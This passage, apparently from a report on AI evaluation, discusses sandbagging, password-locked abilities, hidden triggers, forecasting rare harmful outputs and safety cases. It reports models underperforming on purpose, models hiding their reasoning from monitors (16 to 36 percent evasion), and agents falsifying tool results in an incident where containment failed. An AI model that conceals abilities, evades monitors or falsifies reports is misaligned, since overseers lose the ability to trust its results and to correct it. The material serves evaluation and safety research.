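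Randomness in the model's replies weakens the lower bound only slightly. A model that can't tell two inputs apart passes on both by luck with probability at most 1/4, or (1/4)ᵐ if the judge tests each input m times.

A more serious problem is that the echo test measures something language models can do easily. A model that can repeat its prompt passes even if it understands none of it. The floor applies to the model's ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary for a task but may not be sufficient.

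The proof also shows only that a suitable set of replies exists, not that a real model could work them out. To imitate a weaker model exactly, a model would have to predict every mistake the weaker one would make. This is hard, and a model that did it imperfectly might be detected.

### Can concealment leave signs?

A model that imperfectly imitates a weaker model will differ from it on some inputs. An evaluator who tests one of those inputs and notices the difference knows that the model is not the weaker one. This doesn't prove that the model is hiding its ability, because an honest model could have an unusual pattern of mistakes. The evaluator needs some idea of how an honestly weak model behaves, and this was hard to judge in the sandbagging game.

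Mahran reviews experiments in which concealment did leave signs. In one, researchers added random noise to models' weights. Models that weren't told to underperform got worse, but models that were told to underperform improved at some level of noise in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. In other experiments, fine-tuning on a few good answers recovered abilities that researchers had locked behind a password. Both methods change the model, so the theorem about a fixed model doesn't cover them. Adding noise also requires access to the weights.

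Written reasoning can also expose concealment. A monitor that read the reasoning of models underperforming on purpose missed 2 to 6 percent of the successful attempts when the models didn't know about it. It missed 16 to 36 percent when they knew about it and tried to hide from it.

Logs can help because they contain records that the model doesn't write. If an agent reports that it ran a program's tests but the harness recorded no such command, the report is false, whatever the agent wrote in its reasoning. Mahran proves that if the evaluator checks sources against each other, a model that controls one source and can't affect the others can hide only what none of the others show. In practice, the model can sometimes affect the other sources. Agents in the Hugging Face incident, for example, falsified some tool results.

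### Forecasting failures from near misses

Worst-case theorems don't show that typical models have hidden triggers, as Srivastava acknowledges. The probability of many failures rises gradually from one prompt to another, and an evaluator can use this to forecast failures too rare to appear in the tests.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability p that each test prompt produces the behaviour, even when the model's actual reply is harmless. They then look at how p rises among the most dangerous prompts. In their forecasting model, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p for the most dangerous prompt by a constant factor.

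For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing instructions for a poison, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase in prompts, it reaches 6.1 and then 4.1, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should have a chance of about 1.7 percent. The evaluator has forecast a serious risk from 1,000 prompts that probably produced no harmful reply.

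Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, and 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the prompt set sizes they tried, the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time, a more dangerous error than overestimating it.

Most of these experiments used the log-probability of a specific harmful reply, which many closed models don't provide. Jones and colleagues also tried estimating p by sampling 100 or more replies per prompt, which worked reasonably well on a smaller scale but took much more compute.

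The method does not need 300,000 tests because each prompt gives a graded probability instead of a yes or no. It therefore depends on dangerous prompts having near misses. A model with a password gives none, because it replies exactly as a safe model would without the password. The forecasts also assume that test prompts and real ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when attackers change their methods.

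### What monitoring in use adds

A developer who monitors a model after release can see what real inputs look like. If a service receives a million requests a day, 300,000 arrive in about seven hours, and a behaviour that occurs on 1 in 100,000 requests would appear about three times among them on average. Jones and colleagues suggest using this traffic to update their forecasts, so that developers can act when the worst prompts come close to producing a failure.

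Without such a warning, monitoring detects a failure only after it has happened. Late detection may be acceptable for a rude reply, but not for help with a biological weapon. A monitor that reads only text can't detect a model that keeps imitating a weaker one. The developer normally holds the monitoring data, so an outside evaluator needs an agreement to see it.

### Claims in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers support its claims with tests and other evidence, and the limits on testing affect some of these claims far more than others.

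| Claim | What black-box evidence can support |
|---|---|
| The model can do a task | One success is enough if others can reproduce it. |
| The model fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs like those tested | About 3,000 independent tests without a failure support this with 95 percent confidence. |
| It fails equally rarely in use | The developer also has to show that the tests represent real use and that the model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test. |
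| The model has no hidden trigger | Tests can rule out triggers that are common among the inputs tried, but not a secret password. |
| The model can't do a task | Failed attempts support this only if the model was trying. |

Claims of inability matter most for dangerous skills. A developer might argue that a model needs no special safeguards because it can't help anyone make a weapon. Mahran concludes that such an argument, when based only on behaviour, has to assume that the model is cooperating. The developer should state that assumption and give evidence for it, for instance that fine-tuning on correct answers didn't improve the score. Such evidence makes it less likely that the model is hiding the skill, but doesn't rule it out.

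A developer can also argue that the model couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried, because it runs on an isolated computer or because another system checks its actions. This argument doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, but it does depend on the barriers holding. OpenAI's barriers failed in the Hugging Face incident. If barriers pass a test, that shows only that the people or models who attacked them in the test didn't get past them.
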